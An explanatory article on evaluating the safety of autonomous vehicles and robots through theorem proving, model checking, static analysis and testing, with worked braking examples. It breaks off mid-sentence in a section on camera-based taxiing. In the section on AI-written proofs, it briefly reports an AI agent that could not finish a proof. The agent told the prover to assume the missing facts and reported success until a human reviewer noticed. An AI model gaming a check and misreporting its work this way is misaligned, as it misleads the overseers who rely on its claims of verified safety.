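# Safety evaluation of autonomous systems by theorem proving, model checking, static analysis and physical testing

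## Safety claims, evidence and uncertainty

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, drone or mobile robot, that chooses its own actions in a physical environment with little or no human control. Before it is used around people, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers can gather evidence for that decision in four main ways. They can prove theorems about a mathematical model of the machine, have a computer search every state of such a model, analyse the machine's code, or run the machine and record what happens. None of these methods is enough alone, and combining their results is also difficult.

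### A claim about a braking car

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a radar and a camera detect the vehicle ahead, software estimates its distance from their signals, a controller decides whether to brake, and the brakes slow the car. Each of these is a component, a part of the system with defined inputs and outputs. The system's autonomy is limited to one decision made without the driver, but the technology is common. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 20 manufacturers have now kept a promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

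A safety claim is a statement precise enough to support with evidence. It specifies the harm, the conditions of use and, where needed, the tolerated probability. "The car is safe" is too vague to check. A checkable claim might be that on dry highways in daylight, at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), the car runs into a vehicle ahead less than once per million hours of driving. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) use this rate in a sample requirement in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, as an illustration and not as a standard. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous driving. They point out that gathering real-world data on that scale would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time.

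The dry highway, the daylight and the speed limit are the operating domain, the conditions under which the system should work and the claim holds. Under other conditions, the evidence may be worthless. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 24, 2026 from the US road-safety regulator, reports preliminary tests in which cars of the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The regulator proposed to give major manufacturers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet its braking standard. According to the trade magazine Fleet Maintenance, the standard requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle in front at up to 62 mph. The standard consists of test scenarios that a car must pass and sets no tolerated probability, so passing it is not the same as satisfying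 the claim above.

To get from the claim to something an engineer can check, one needs a model: a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, with enough detail left out to make analysis possible. A very simple one gives the distance *d* that the car needs to stop behind a stationary vehicle:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. At 62 mph (27.8 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 57 metres to stop. The perception software must therefore report a stopped vehicle from at least 57 metres away, and an engineer might require 60 to leave a margin. Engineers often write such a requirement as a contract, in which the component must deliver a guarantee if its surroundings meet an assumption, such as clear air.

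### The requirement, and whether it is the right one

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* phrases the validation question as "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

Verifying a system against its requirements and checking that the requirements are complete both matter. Suppose a car's only requirement is to avoid touching the vehicle ahead. A car that brakes hard at every shadow meets that requirement but endangers the driver behind. This is a current concern, since NHTSA has asked for public comment on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Even rigorous mathematical verification would not expose the problem, because the requirement does not cover unnecessary braking, and someone has to notice that omission.

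A method is sound if whatever it reports as established follows from its stated assumptions. If a sound analysis reports that the controller never divides by zero, then no input that satisfies the assumptions makes it do so. Soundness does not guarantee that the assumptions are true. A proof that the car halts within 57 metres might assume a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The proof is still sound on an icy road, but the car cannot brake that hard there and may crash. Much of the argument about formal methods in robotics is about such assumptions rather than the logic, which is rarely disputed.

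### What each method examines

In theorem proving, a person derives the claim from the assumptions of a mathematical model, usually with software that checks each step. The theorem might be that the car never hits a stationary vehicle, for any speed and starting distance that satisfy the stopping formula.

In model checking, a program explores every state a model can reach, where a state is one combination of values such as "obstacle near, brakes off". If the program finds a state that violates the requirement, it prints the sequence of steps leading there, which makes the method good at finding design mistakes.

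Static analysis examines the program text without running it. It can establish, for instance, that no calculation in the controller overflows, but not how much friction the road provides, because the text doesn't contain that information. The methods overlap somewhat. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), for example, classifies proofs about annotated program code as static analysis.

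Testing examines a system's behaviour in a simulator or on the physical machine. Engineers choose a finite number of cases from a usually infinite set, run them, and compare the results with what they expected. A pass shows that the system behaved correctly in that case, and any conclusion about other cases needs further argument.

### Realism against coverage

Evaluators don't apply the most thorough method to the most realistic description of a system, mostly because doing so would take too many resources. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly, using three methods that ranged from the most thorough to the most realistic. Model checking covered every state of a model that left out most of the physics. Simulation included the physics and the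 robot's real code but only sampled the possibilities. Experiments with the actual robot were the most realistic, but the team ran the fewest of them because they required time, equipment and human volunteers who had to be kept safe. The same constraint applies to autonomous cars, since a team can simulate a million near-collisions overnight but can stage far fewer on a track.

Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) explain in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* why making the models more realistic tends not to solve this problem. Formal models of robots often ignore the surroundings or treat them as fixed and known, and adding the missing detail often produces a model too large to analyse. Static analysis fits the same pattern, although it is not on Webster and colleagues' line. It can cover every path through the actual code, rather than an abstraction of it, but it cannot show whether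 the radar reading was right.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves physically. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to factors such as friction, bending materials and sensor noise, which simulators reproduce poorly. The paper describes the usual compromise as simulating during development and keeping physical tests for validation. This is sensible, but it means developers discover the gap late. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, the requirements for a robot arm for catching space debris appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into hardware limits on a physical testbed.

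### Where uncertainty gets in

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the world, such as whether the radar drops out on a given trip. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as whether the model includes everything that matters. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, for example by giving a better estimate of how often the radar drops out, but it will not stop the radar from dropping out.

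Whatever the method, there are six places to look:

- The requirement may be wrong or incomplete, as with the car that brakes at shadows.
- The model may leave out something that matters. The stopping formula has a level road and a stationary obstacle built into it.
- The model's parameters may be off. With worn tyres that manage only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 86 metres to stop instead of 57, and a sensor that reports at 60 metres is no longer good enough.
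- The tool may have a bug. Provers, analysers and simulators are programs too, and Webster and colleagues add that people make mistakes when they enter models and requirements, even with some automated translation.
- The sample of tests may miss the dangerous combination.
- The surroundings may differ from those the designers had in mind, or change later. Leahy and colleagues stress the "unknown unknowns" here, since nobody can model an aspect of the environment that nobody has thought of.

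A proof only partly avoids the sampling problem, because it relies on a deceleration value that somebody had to measure on a finite number of roads.

Most of the six uncertainties are epistemic, which makes it hard to combine them into a single number. A radar dropout rate fits easily into a calculation, but there is no obvious way to measure the chance that the requirement is wrong, so an assessor has to judge it. An assessor's confidence in a claim is their degree of belief, as a probability, that the claim is true. This differs from a confidence level, which is the share of repeated samples in which a statistical procedure would give a correct bound. Suppose a test team reports, at a 95% confidence level, that the brakes fail in fewer than one emergency in a thousand. The 95% describes the team's procedure, so an assessor who learns that the team used only new tyres may have much less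 than 95% confidence in the claim for cars on the road. A safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to address both the confidence level and the assessor's confidence.

A system divided into components can also fail when every component meets its own requirement. Suppose the perception software reports the stopped vehicle at 60 metres, as required, but the report reaches the controller 0.2 seconds late. By then the car is about 54 metres away and needs 57 metres to stop. The controller reacts within its permitted 0.3 seconds and the brakes deliver their full force, but the car still hits the obstacle at roughly 13 mph. No requirement covered the age of the report. This is an interaction hazard, a dangerous state produced by the way components, people and surroundings affect one another.

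Learned components, such as a neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images, make all six entries on the list worse. The requirement is hard to state formally because there is no accepted formula for what counts as a pedestrian in an image, and Farrell and colleagues describe specifying perception as an open problem. Useful simplified models of a network are hard to produce. The network's parameters come from training data, so a measured error rate applies only to data that resemble the training set. Large networks are difficult for verification tools to handle. A handful of passed tests is weaker evidence than usual, because a small change to an image can change the output. New surroundings may contain objects unlike anything in the training data. If the component goes on learning after deployment, the original verification may no longer apply to it.

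### What engineers and researchers do in practice

Surveys suggest that only a minority of studies combine methods, at least among formal methods such as theorem proving and model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Three quarters used a single formal approach, and 17% combined several, up from 13% in a 2019 survey. Model checking appeared in 130 papers and theorem proving in 18. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a learned component, though the number has been rising since 2018.

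The search terms behind these figures named model checking and theorem proving, which favours them over approaches that the terms left out. The two surveys also searched differently, so the rise from 13% to 17% is weak evidence of a trend. The 17% covers only combinations of formal methods with each other, so it would exclude a team that paired model checking with road tests.

Chur and colleagues mapped 247 papers about testing robots. They found 43 on simulation-based testing and 13 on tests in the real world. Only seven were about integration tests, which check whether components work together, even though interaction hazards arise between components.

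Published research may not reflect what practitioners do. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners. For checking autonomous components, simulation-based testing was the most common method (20%), followed by unit and integration testing (19%) and manual reviews (18%). Automated analysis of models was the least common (3%). Of 32 respondents, 56% said that they had specifically verified the autonomous functions. Of 36 respondents, 83% checked performance and 56% checked safety. The survey is a poor guide to practice at a driverless-car company in 2026, because the samples are small, 40% of the respondents came from the space industry, and the answers date from 2019, when only 12% of the components used machine learning. It does suggest that few of the people building these systems used the methods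 researchers publish on most, especially model checking.

The 11 projects in Farrell and colleagues' workshop report are more mixed in their methods. Eight used simulation, several of them alongside model checking, proofs or monitors that watch the running system, though such projects are to be expected at a workshop of verification specialists. The participants still concluded that how to combine the outputs of different techniques "remains an open question". They were unsure whether results from different methods deserve different levels of confidence, whether overall confidence can be quantified, and even whether two techniques applied to the same system are checking the same property.

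## What theorem proving establishes

A road test of automatic braking uses particular numbers, such as a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 45 metres to a stopped van. A theorem can use variables instead. A proof that a car with speed *v* and braking *b* never hits the van holds for all of the infinitely many values of *v* and *b* that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

The controller may also keep making decisions for years, and a proof cannot check them one at a time, so it uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant is therefore true after any number of steps, and if it also rules out a collision, the car never collides.

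Cars and robots are awkward to reason about because they combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A car's controller decides to brake or accelerate, for example, and between decisions the car moves as differential equations describe. Engineers call such systems hybrid systems. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating theorems about hybrid systems, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains the logic's basic formula, [α]*P*, which means that every state the hybrid system α can reach satisfies *P*.

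### When may the car accelerate?

Take a car at speed *v*, heading straight for a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. It can brake at *b* and accelerate at up to *A*, and its controller makes a new decision at least every *e* seconds. In the worst case the controller allows full acceleration and then has no chance to react for the whole *e* seconds. By then the car has covered *ev* + *Ae*²/2 and is moving at *v* + *Ae*. Braking from that speed takes another (*v* + *Ae*)²/(2*b*). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for accelerating safely:

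*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Ae*²/2 + *ev*)

When *A* = 0, this is the stopping formula from the previous section, with *e* as the delay. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with *b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *e* = 0.1, covers 2.0 metres while accelerating and 40.8 while braking, so it needs 42.8 metres.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that this condition keeps a robot from hitting stationary obstacles. Their robot drives along curves in a plane. On a straight line the theorem is short enough to go through in full:

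```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d > v²/(2b)  →
  [ ( ( a := −b  ∪  (?v = 0; a := 0)  ∪  (?safe; a := A) );
      t := 0;
      { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e }
    )* ]  d > 0
```

The second line lists the controller's options: brake, stay put if already stopped, or accelerate if the condition `safe` holds. The symbol ∪ means that any of the options may happen, and a question mark introduces a test that a run must pass to continue. The line in curly brackets describes the physics, in which the distance shrinks at rate *v*, the speed changes at rate *a*, and the motion lasts at most *e* seconds without the car rolling backwards. The asterisk means that the whole sequence repeats any number of times. Since the motion may end at any moment up to *e*, the theorem also covers the moments between decisions.

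### The proof

The invariant is *d* > *v*²/(2*b*), which means that the car will stop in time if it brakes now. At 20 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, *d* must be more than 40 metres. The proof has three parts.

1. The invariant holds at the start, because the theorem assumes it. A parked car with any gap in front satisfies it.
2. The invariant rules out a collision. Since *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative, *d* must be greater than zero.
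3. Every round preserves the invariant, whichever option the controller takes:
   - If the car brakes for *t* seconds, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop both shrink by *vt* − *bt*²/2, so the first remains larger.
   - If the car stays put, nothing changes.
   - If the car accelerates for *t* seconds, the remaining distance is *d* − *vt* − *At*²/2 and the car needs (*v* + *At*)²/(2*b*) to stop. Requiring the first to exceed the second gives the `safe` condition again, with *t* in place of *e*. The controller has already checked it for *e*, and a shorter time only makes it easier to meet.

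In KeYmaera X, each of these moves applies a rule. One rule splits a choice into separate cases, another turns a passed test into an assumption, and others deal with the differential equation. This leaves an inequality about real numbers, and a procedure called quantifier elimination decides whether it is true for all values. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) works through a smaller example in the same way, with a variable that either grows or, if it is above one, drops by one.

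The straight-line case is easy because the differential equation has a simple solution. On a curve, the solution contains sines and cosines, and quantifier elimination no longer works. Mitsch and colleagues therefore used differential invariants, which are properties one can check from the rates of change without solving the equation. For example, the robot's direction is represented by an arrow of length 1, and this length stays constant because the arrow's tip always moves at right angles to the arrow. They also showed that the robot stays within a square around its last position, with the square's size depending on speed and time, and this was enough to prove the theorem without computing the exact path.

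### Sensor and actuator error as worst-case bounds

The model so far assumes exact position and speed readings and brakes that respond exactly as commanded. Mitsch and colleagues drop these assumptions one by one. If the position reading may be off by up to Δ, the controller adds Δ to the required distance. If the speed reading may be too low, the controller uses the highest speed consistent with it. If slippery ground may weaken the brakes, the controller calculates the distance for full acceleration followed by the weakest braking. They also allow obstacles to move at up to a known top speed. The table applies their formulas to the car above.

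| Change to the assumptions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 m |
| Position reading off by up to 1 m | 43.8 m |
| Speed reading off by up to 0.5 m/s | 44.9 m |
| Obstacle may approach at up to 2 m/s | 51.1 m |
| Brakes deliver at least 80% of 5 m/s² | 53.0 m |

Braking matters most here. If the engineers assume 5 metres per second squared but the wet road allows only 4, the controller lets the car accelerate when it is just over 42.8 metres from the obstacle, although it now needs 53.0 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (20 mph). As on the icy road in the previous section, the proof is still sound but its assumption is false.

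The bounds are intervals without probabilities, so a position error of 0.9 metres counts the same whether it occurs daily or once in a decade. This is useful when the distribution of errors is unknown, but the interval must contain every error that ever occurs. Mitsch and colleagues point out that if an engineer takes Δ from a GPS specification that holds 99% of the time, the result is only a probability of safety.

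Their other assumptions are mostly reasonable, but there are quite a few:

- The robot is a point that drives forward along arcs, and its controller always reacts within the time limit.
- Brake weakness stays constant within one control cycle.
- Even with an inexact speedometer, the robot knows when it has stopped.
- Each kind of error has its own theorem, so a robot with all of them at once would need another proof.

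Worst-case reasoning also makes robots slow. With 25 centimetres of clearance in a doorway, one example robot may drive at up to 0.61 metres per second past stationary obstacles. If obstacles can move at 1 metre per second, the limit drops to 0.12 metres per second. A robot with a slower controller can't use the door if obstacles can move at 2 metres per second, because no speed is safe.

### What remains uncertain after a proof

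The first uncertainty is whether the requirement is the right one. When obstacles move, nobody can rule out collisions, since a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot has stopped before any contact. Because a robot could meet this requirement by stopping right in front of a cyclist who has no time to react, they also prove a stricter version that leaves the other party room to react and brake. A robot that never moves would satisfy both, so they also prove that the robot can reach its goal. For a robot crossing an intersection, this proof also assumes that the other vehicle never stops, because a vehicle parked in the middle could block the way forever.

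The physical model is harder to check. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, argue that the gap between simulators and reality affects formal models just as much, since nobody can model a physical object exactly. Farrell and colleagues report that the space-debris arm from the previous section ran into its hardware limits even though the team had used both simulation and the program verifier Dafny. This is a good reason to combine proofs with tests, as the tool ScenicProver does.

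A model can also contain a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) presents methods for finding modelling errors that would let an engineer prove a faulty controller safe. For example, a modeller of the braking car might add *d* > 0 to the limits on the motion, after the & sign, because a car can't drive through a van. The model then excludes every run in which the car reaches the van, so even a controller that always accelerates is provably "safe". The prover can't detect this mistake, because the proof itself is correct.

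The theorem is about a model's rule for when the robot may accelerate, and a real program has to follow that rule with rounded numbers on real hardware. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that proved that a C program implements the same kind of obstacle avoidance, but argued about the robot's motion only on paper. The two proofs complement each other, provided both describe the same algorithm. People can also make mistakes when putting numbers into a proved formula. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 metre per second, with acceleration and braking of 1 metre per second squared and a cycle of 0.05 seconds, the formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved gives a distance of 1.70 metres. Their table of example distances lists 0.61 metres, the value for a stationary obstacle. Monitors derived from the proof can catch some of these problems while the robot is running.

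The proof checker is the smallest of the four worries. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes a design in which only the core applies the rules, and the user interface and automatic search must go through it. A bug in the search may waste time, but it should not produce a false theorem. A bug in the core could, and so could one in the outside programs that do the arithmetic, such as Z3 and Mathematica. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) notes that many of the techniques had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

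### AI-written proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to theorem proving was the labour of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand, and instead uses Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool with no special training in theorem proving, to write them. An unreliable tool is acceptable here because the prover checks every step.

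AI can now do this for hybrid systems too. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear plant. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X reports where it fails, and the model summarises what it has learned and tries again. It proved all five, within a budget of $24 each, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. The coolant proof had taken a human expert three days, and the AI found one in about 47 minutes for $7. Its proofs include the invariants, which usually take the most insight. In a second experiment, the AI also worked out the conditions under which a controller is safe, like the braking condition above, for four of the five problems. People supplied the physical models and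 the goals.

The largest example is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. It covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor; proofs normally assume such a model is correct. It still took substantial human effort, since the two researchers designed the overall plan and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem limits what the system may output but does not require it to output anything, so they ran the system to confirm that it does. A similar proof for a braking controller would show that it never sends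 a wrong command, but not that it sends the right one in time.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp reports that AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software with 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single comparison, between six weeks of a junior developer's time and about six hours of supervision. On the benchmark *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but completing whole repositories remained difficult.

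A specification can still be wrong when proofs become easier to produce. Philipp's agents swapped two fields when deriving encryption keys for a network connection. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the software tried to connect to an independent program. In another case, an agent that could not complete a proof told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success, but a human reviewer noticed. An agent working on a vehicle proof could similarly assume better brakes than the vehicle has, so someone has to read the assumptions even if nobody reads the proof.

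In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a formal specification helps a model fix software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of 500 real software problems without a formal specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, like the braking requirement that ignores unnecessary braking.

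AI may also reduce this effort. *Specula* (2026) uses agents to write formal specifications of system software for model checking, and concludes that the method can be reliable even though the agents often are not. But software is easier to specify than a vehicle, because an agent can compare the specification with a program that already exists, whereas for a vehicle someone must first describe the physics.

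*Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 physics problems about moving objects. OpenAI's o3 produced a correct model for 70% of them, counting the best of five attempts. That probably understates what AI can do now, since o3 is old and the remaining answers were too complex for the automatic checker rather than clearly wrong. In one of the paper's example models, a single assignment where there should have been a test made the theorem true for every possible answer, because each phase of the motion could last zero seconds. The checker caught this by comparing the model with the textbook solution. A new vehicle has no textbook solution, so its engineers would have to compare the model's predictions with measurements from test runs.

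## What model checking establishes

Proving that a car never hits a van requires someone to find an invariant, but a model checker can work without one. It starts from the system's possible initial states, works out every state that can follow, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches a forbidden state or finds no new states.

### Searching every state

A toy version of the braking car shows how this works. Time runs in one-second steps. The car starts 48 metres from a stopped van, moving at 16 metres per second (36 mph). In each step it travels at its current speed for the whole second, then slows by 8 metres per second if the sensor reported the van. The sensor may miss the van at long range, but its contract guarantees a report at 24 metres or less. Each state consists of the car's distance from the van and its speed.

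After one second the car is 32 metres away, at 8 metres per second if the sensor reported the van and at 16 if it missed. The checker follows both branches, and then the branches of those. It finds ten states in all, one of which is a collision, and prints the path that leads there:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 48 m | 16 m/s | misses |
| 1 s | 32 m | 16 m/s | misses |
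| 2 s | 16 m | 16 m/s | reports |
| 3 s | 0 m | 8 m/s | |

This path is a counterexample. If the engineers tighten the contract so that the sensor must report at 32 metres, the search finds only six states, none of them a collision, so the property holds for every run of the model, however long.

Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always *d* > 0" is written □(*d* > 0), and "whenever the sensor reports, the brakes eventually come on" is written □(report → ◇brakes). A finite run is enough to violate the first formula, but only an endless run can violate the second. Because an endless run through a finite model must revisit some state, the checker looks for a loop in which the brakes never come on.

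### Too many states

Each variable multiplies the number of possible states, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, ran into this "state explosion" when they checked a vehicle control system, and complicated timing made it worse. They turned to bounded model checking, which examines only runs up to a fixed length. It finds counterexamples quickly but usually can't show that none exist.

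Another remedy is abstraction, which leaves out detail so that many real situations become one state. If the abstract model allows everything the real system can do and contains no violations, the real system has none either. But the abstract model may also allow behaviour that is impossible in the real system, so a violation in the model may not be real. In the counterexample above, the car travels at full speed for a second before the brakes have any effect. A real car that started braking at 16 metres would come to rest just as it touched the van. Someone therefore has to replay each counterexample in a more detailed model.

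Engineers can also restrict the search to the part of the system that makes discrete choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, do this for programs that choose actions according to explicit goals and stored information about the world, called beliefs. Such a program usually reacts to alerts, such as "obstacle close", rather than exact sensor values, so it has far fewer states than the physical system. Their tool explores every execution of the actual program, so engineers don't have to write a separate model of it. A successful check establishes that the program never chooses an option that is unsafe according to its beliefs. The program can still crash a car if the radar wrongly reports a clear road.

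### A lane-change planner from industry

König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied model checking to a commercial highway driving system while Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing it. The team checked the part that decides when to move to a faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of C++. Their software translates the code into a model automatically, so they could repeat the check whenever the developers changed it.

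The planner needs traffic to react to, so the team also modelled a straight three-lane highway. Each second, each of the other cars may accelerate at any whole-number rate from −8 to 6 metres per second squared, start a lane change or abandon one. The only restriction is that they must always leave the planner's car able to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking at once. The team checked whether the planner's car could ever run into a vehicle in front of it.

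The checker found two ways the planner could cause a crash. The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In one counterexample, that car pulls out and speeds up while the next car brakes hard, and the planner's car accelerates into the braking one. Tracking two cars ahead would not fix this, because the same thing could happen with three. In the other, the planner decides to move into an empty middle lane but waits two seconds first, and a car from the far lane moves into the same space during the wait. Both crashes also occurred when the team replayed them in a simulator with the full driving software. König and colleagues think ordinary testing would also have found these bugs, but with considerably more effort.

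The run times show the state explosion clearly:

| Other cars | Average time for a full search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | 5.7 days |

These averages make the method look better than it is, because they exclude runs that the team abandoned, some after weeks. Bounded search handled ten other cars in about 20 minutes. Modelling more than two cars never revealed a new kind of bug, which is encouraging, but this is little evidence about junctions or curved roads.

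After the team fixed both bugs in a simplified planner of about 100 lines, the checker proved that the planner never causes such a crash in the model. König and colleagues say they don't know what this proof means for a real car. Their model assumes perfect perception and moves in one-second steps. It is meant to exaggerate the danger, but they have not established by how much. They also consider their tools impractical for neural network planners.

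### The Autoware controller

One-second steps are too coarse for steering, which depends on continuous motion. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii's "model verification" is a proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the previous section, not a state search.

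The model uses coordinates fixed to the vehicle, so the next waypoint on the path moves towards the vehicle:

*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1),  *y*′ = −*vkx*,  *v*′ = *a*

Here *x* and *y* are the waypoint's distances ahead and to the left, *v* is the speed, *k* is the curvature of the vehicle's path and *a* is the acceleration. This form avoids the sines and cosines that make such proofs difficult. In each control cycle, the model's controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that meet certain conditions. The model therefore covers Autoware's formulas without reproducing them, if their results meet those conditions.

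Ishii proved a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to the waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within a set tolerance of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, if the vehicle is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings the vehicle there at the right speed. The theorem doesn't show that Autoware chooses that sequence. Neither property covers obstacles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. Ishii separately investigated whether Autoware's real commands meet the model's conditions by monitoring simulated drives.

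### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Every camera sometimes misses a van, so a search that allows any number of misses will always find a crash. It is more useful to know how likely the crash is. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of analysis on a robot that patrols a nuclear store. They check the robot's logic with an ordinary state search, and a typical requirement is that it stops when radiation exceeds an upper limit. They assess the mission's risks with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that Webster and colleagues also used for their robot that hands over table legs.

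The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose the toy car's sensor misses the van 10% of the time at 48 and 32 metres and always reports it at 24 metres or less. Let *x* be the probability of a crash from the start and *y* the probability after one miss. A second miss makes the crash certain and a report at either point prevents it, so

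*y* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
*x* = 0.1 × *y* + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01

The chance of a crash is 1%. PRISM solves the same kind of equations for models with far more states. To find the probability that the system eventually reaches a crash, the user writes P=? [F crash], where F stands for "finally".

Some events, such as whether the driver ahead will brake, have no sensible probability. A Markov decision process can include these events without assigning them probabilities, and the checker calculates the highest and lowest probability of an outcome across every way they could turn out. If fog raises the sensor's miss rate from 10% to 30%, and nobody knows when there will be fog, the toy car's chance of a crash is between 1% and 9%.

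### Where the probabilities come from

A probability computed by a model checker is only as accurate as the input probabilities, even if it is reported to seven digits. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares assumed perception failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The higher probability produced visibly more accidents, as expected, but only measurement can determine which assumption is right.

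Suppose engineers run a braking system for 30,000 control cycles and see no failures. If they enter the observed failure rate, which is zero, the model will show that the system never fails. A more careful engineer looks for the highest rate that is still compatible with the test. With a failure rate of *p* per cycle, the chance of 30,000 cycles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^30,000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1 in 10,000, which is therefore the upper bound at a 95% confidence level. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 cycles is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000:

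| Failure rate per cycle | Chance of a failure in 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| 0 (the observed rate) | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the 95% upper bound) | 9.5% |

For the last row, a model checker would print 0.0951671. Most of these digits are meaningless, since the true figure could easily be ten times lower. A system that fails once in 100,000 cycles would pass the same test 74% of the time. At ten cycles per second, 1,000 cycles cover less than two minutes of driving. Over an hour, the bound rises to 97%, which is useless. To lower the two-minute bound to 1%, the engineers would need about 300,000 cycles without a failure.

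Engineers can represent this uncertainty in the model in several ways instead of choosing a single number. An interval Markov model takes a range for each probability, such as 0 to 1 in 10,000, and the checker returns a range for the answer, here 0 to 9.5%. A parametric model leaves the probability as a variable, *p*, and the checker returns a formula. For the toy car the formula is *p*², so halving the sensor's miss rate cuts the chance of a crash to a quarter. Engineers can put new measurements into the formula without repeating the search, although for large models the formula can become unmanageable.

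Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it with each result. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after 30,000 cycles without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is 1,000/31,001, or 3.2%. Unlike the 95% bound, this is a degree of belief, so an assessor can use it directly when deciding how confident to be. But it depends on the starting distribution. An assessor who also counts 270,000 earlier failure-free cycles of a nearly identical system gets 0.33%. The assessor has to judge whether the older system is similar enough to count, since this can't be calculated.

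### A camera inside the control loop

Nobody can work out the probabilities for a camera and a neural network from first principles, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured them in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers planes along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading, and a controller then steers straight, left or right.

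The team ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer, and counted how often it gave each answer. For the heading, the results were:

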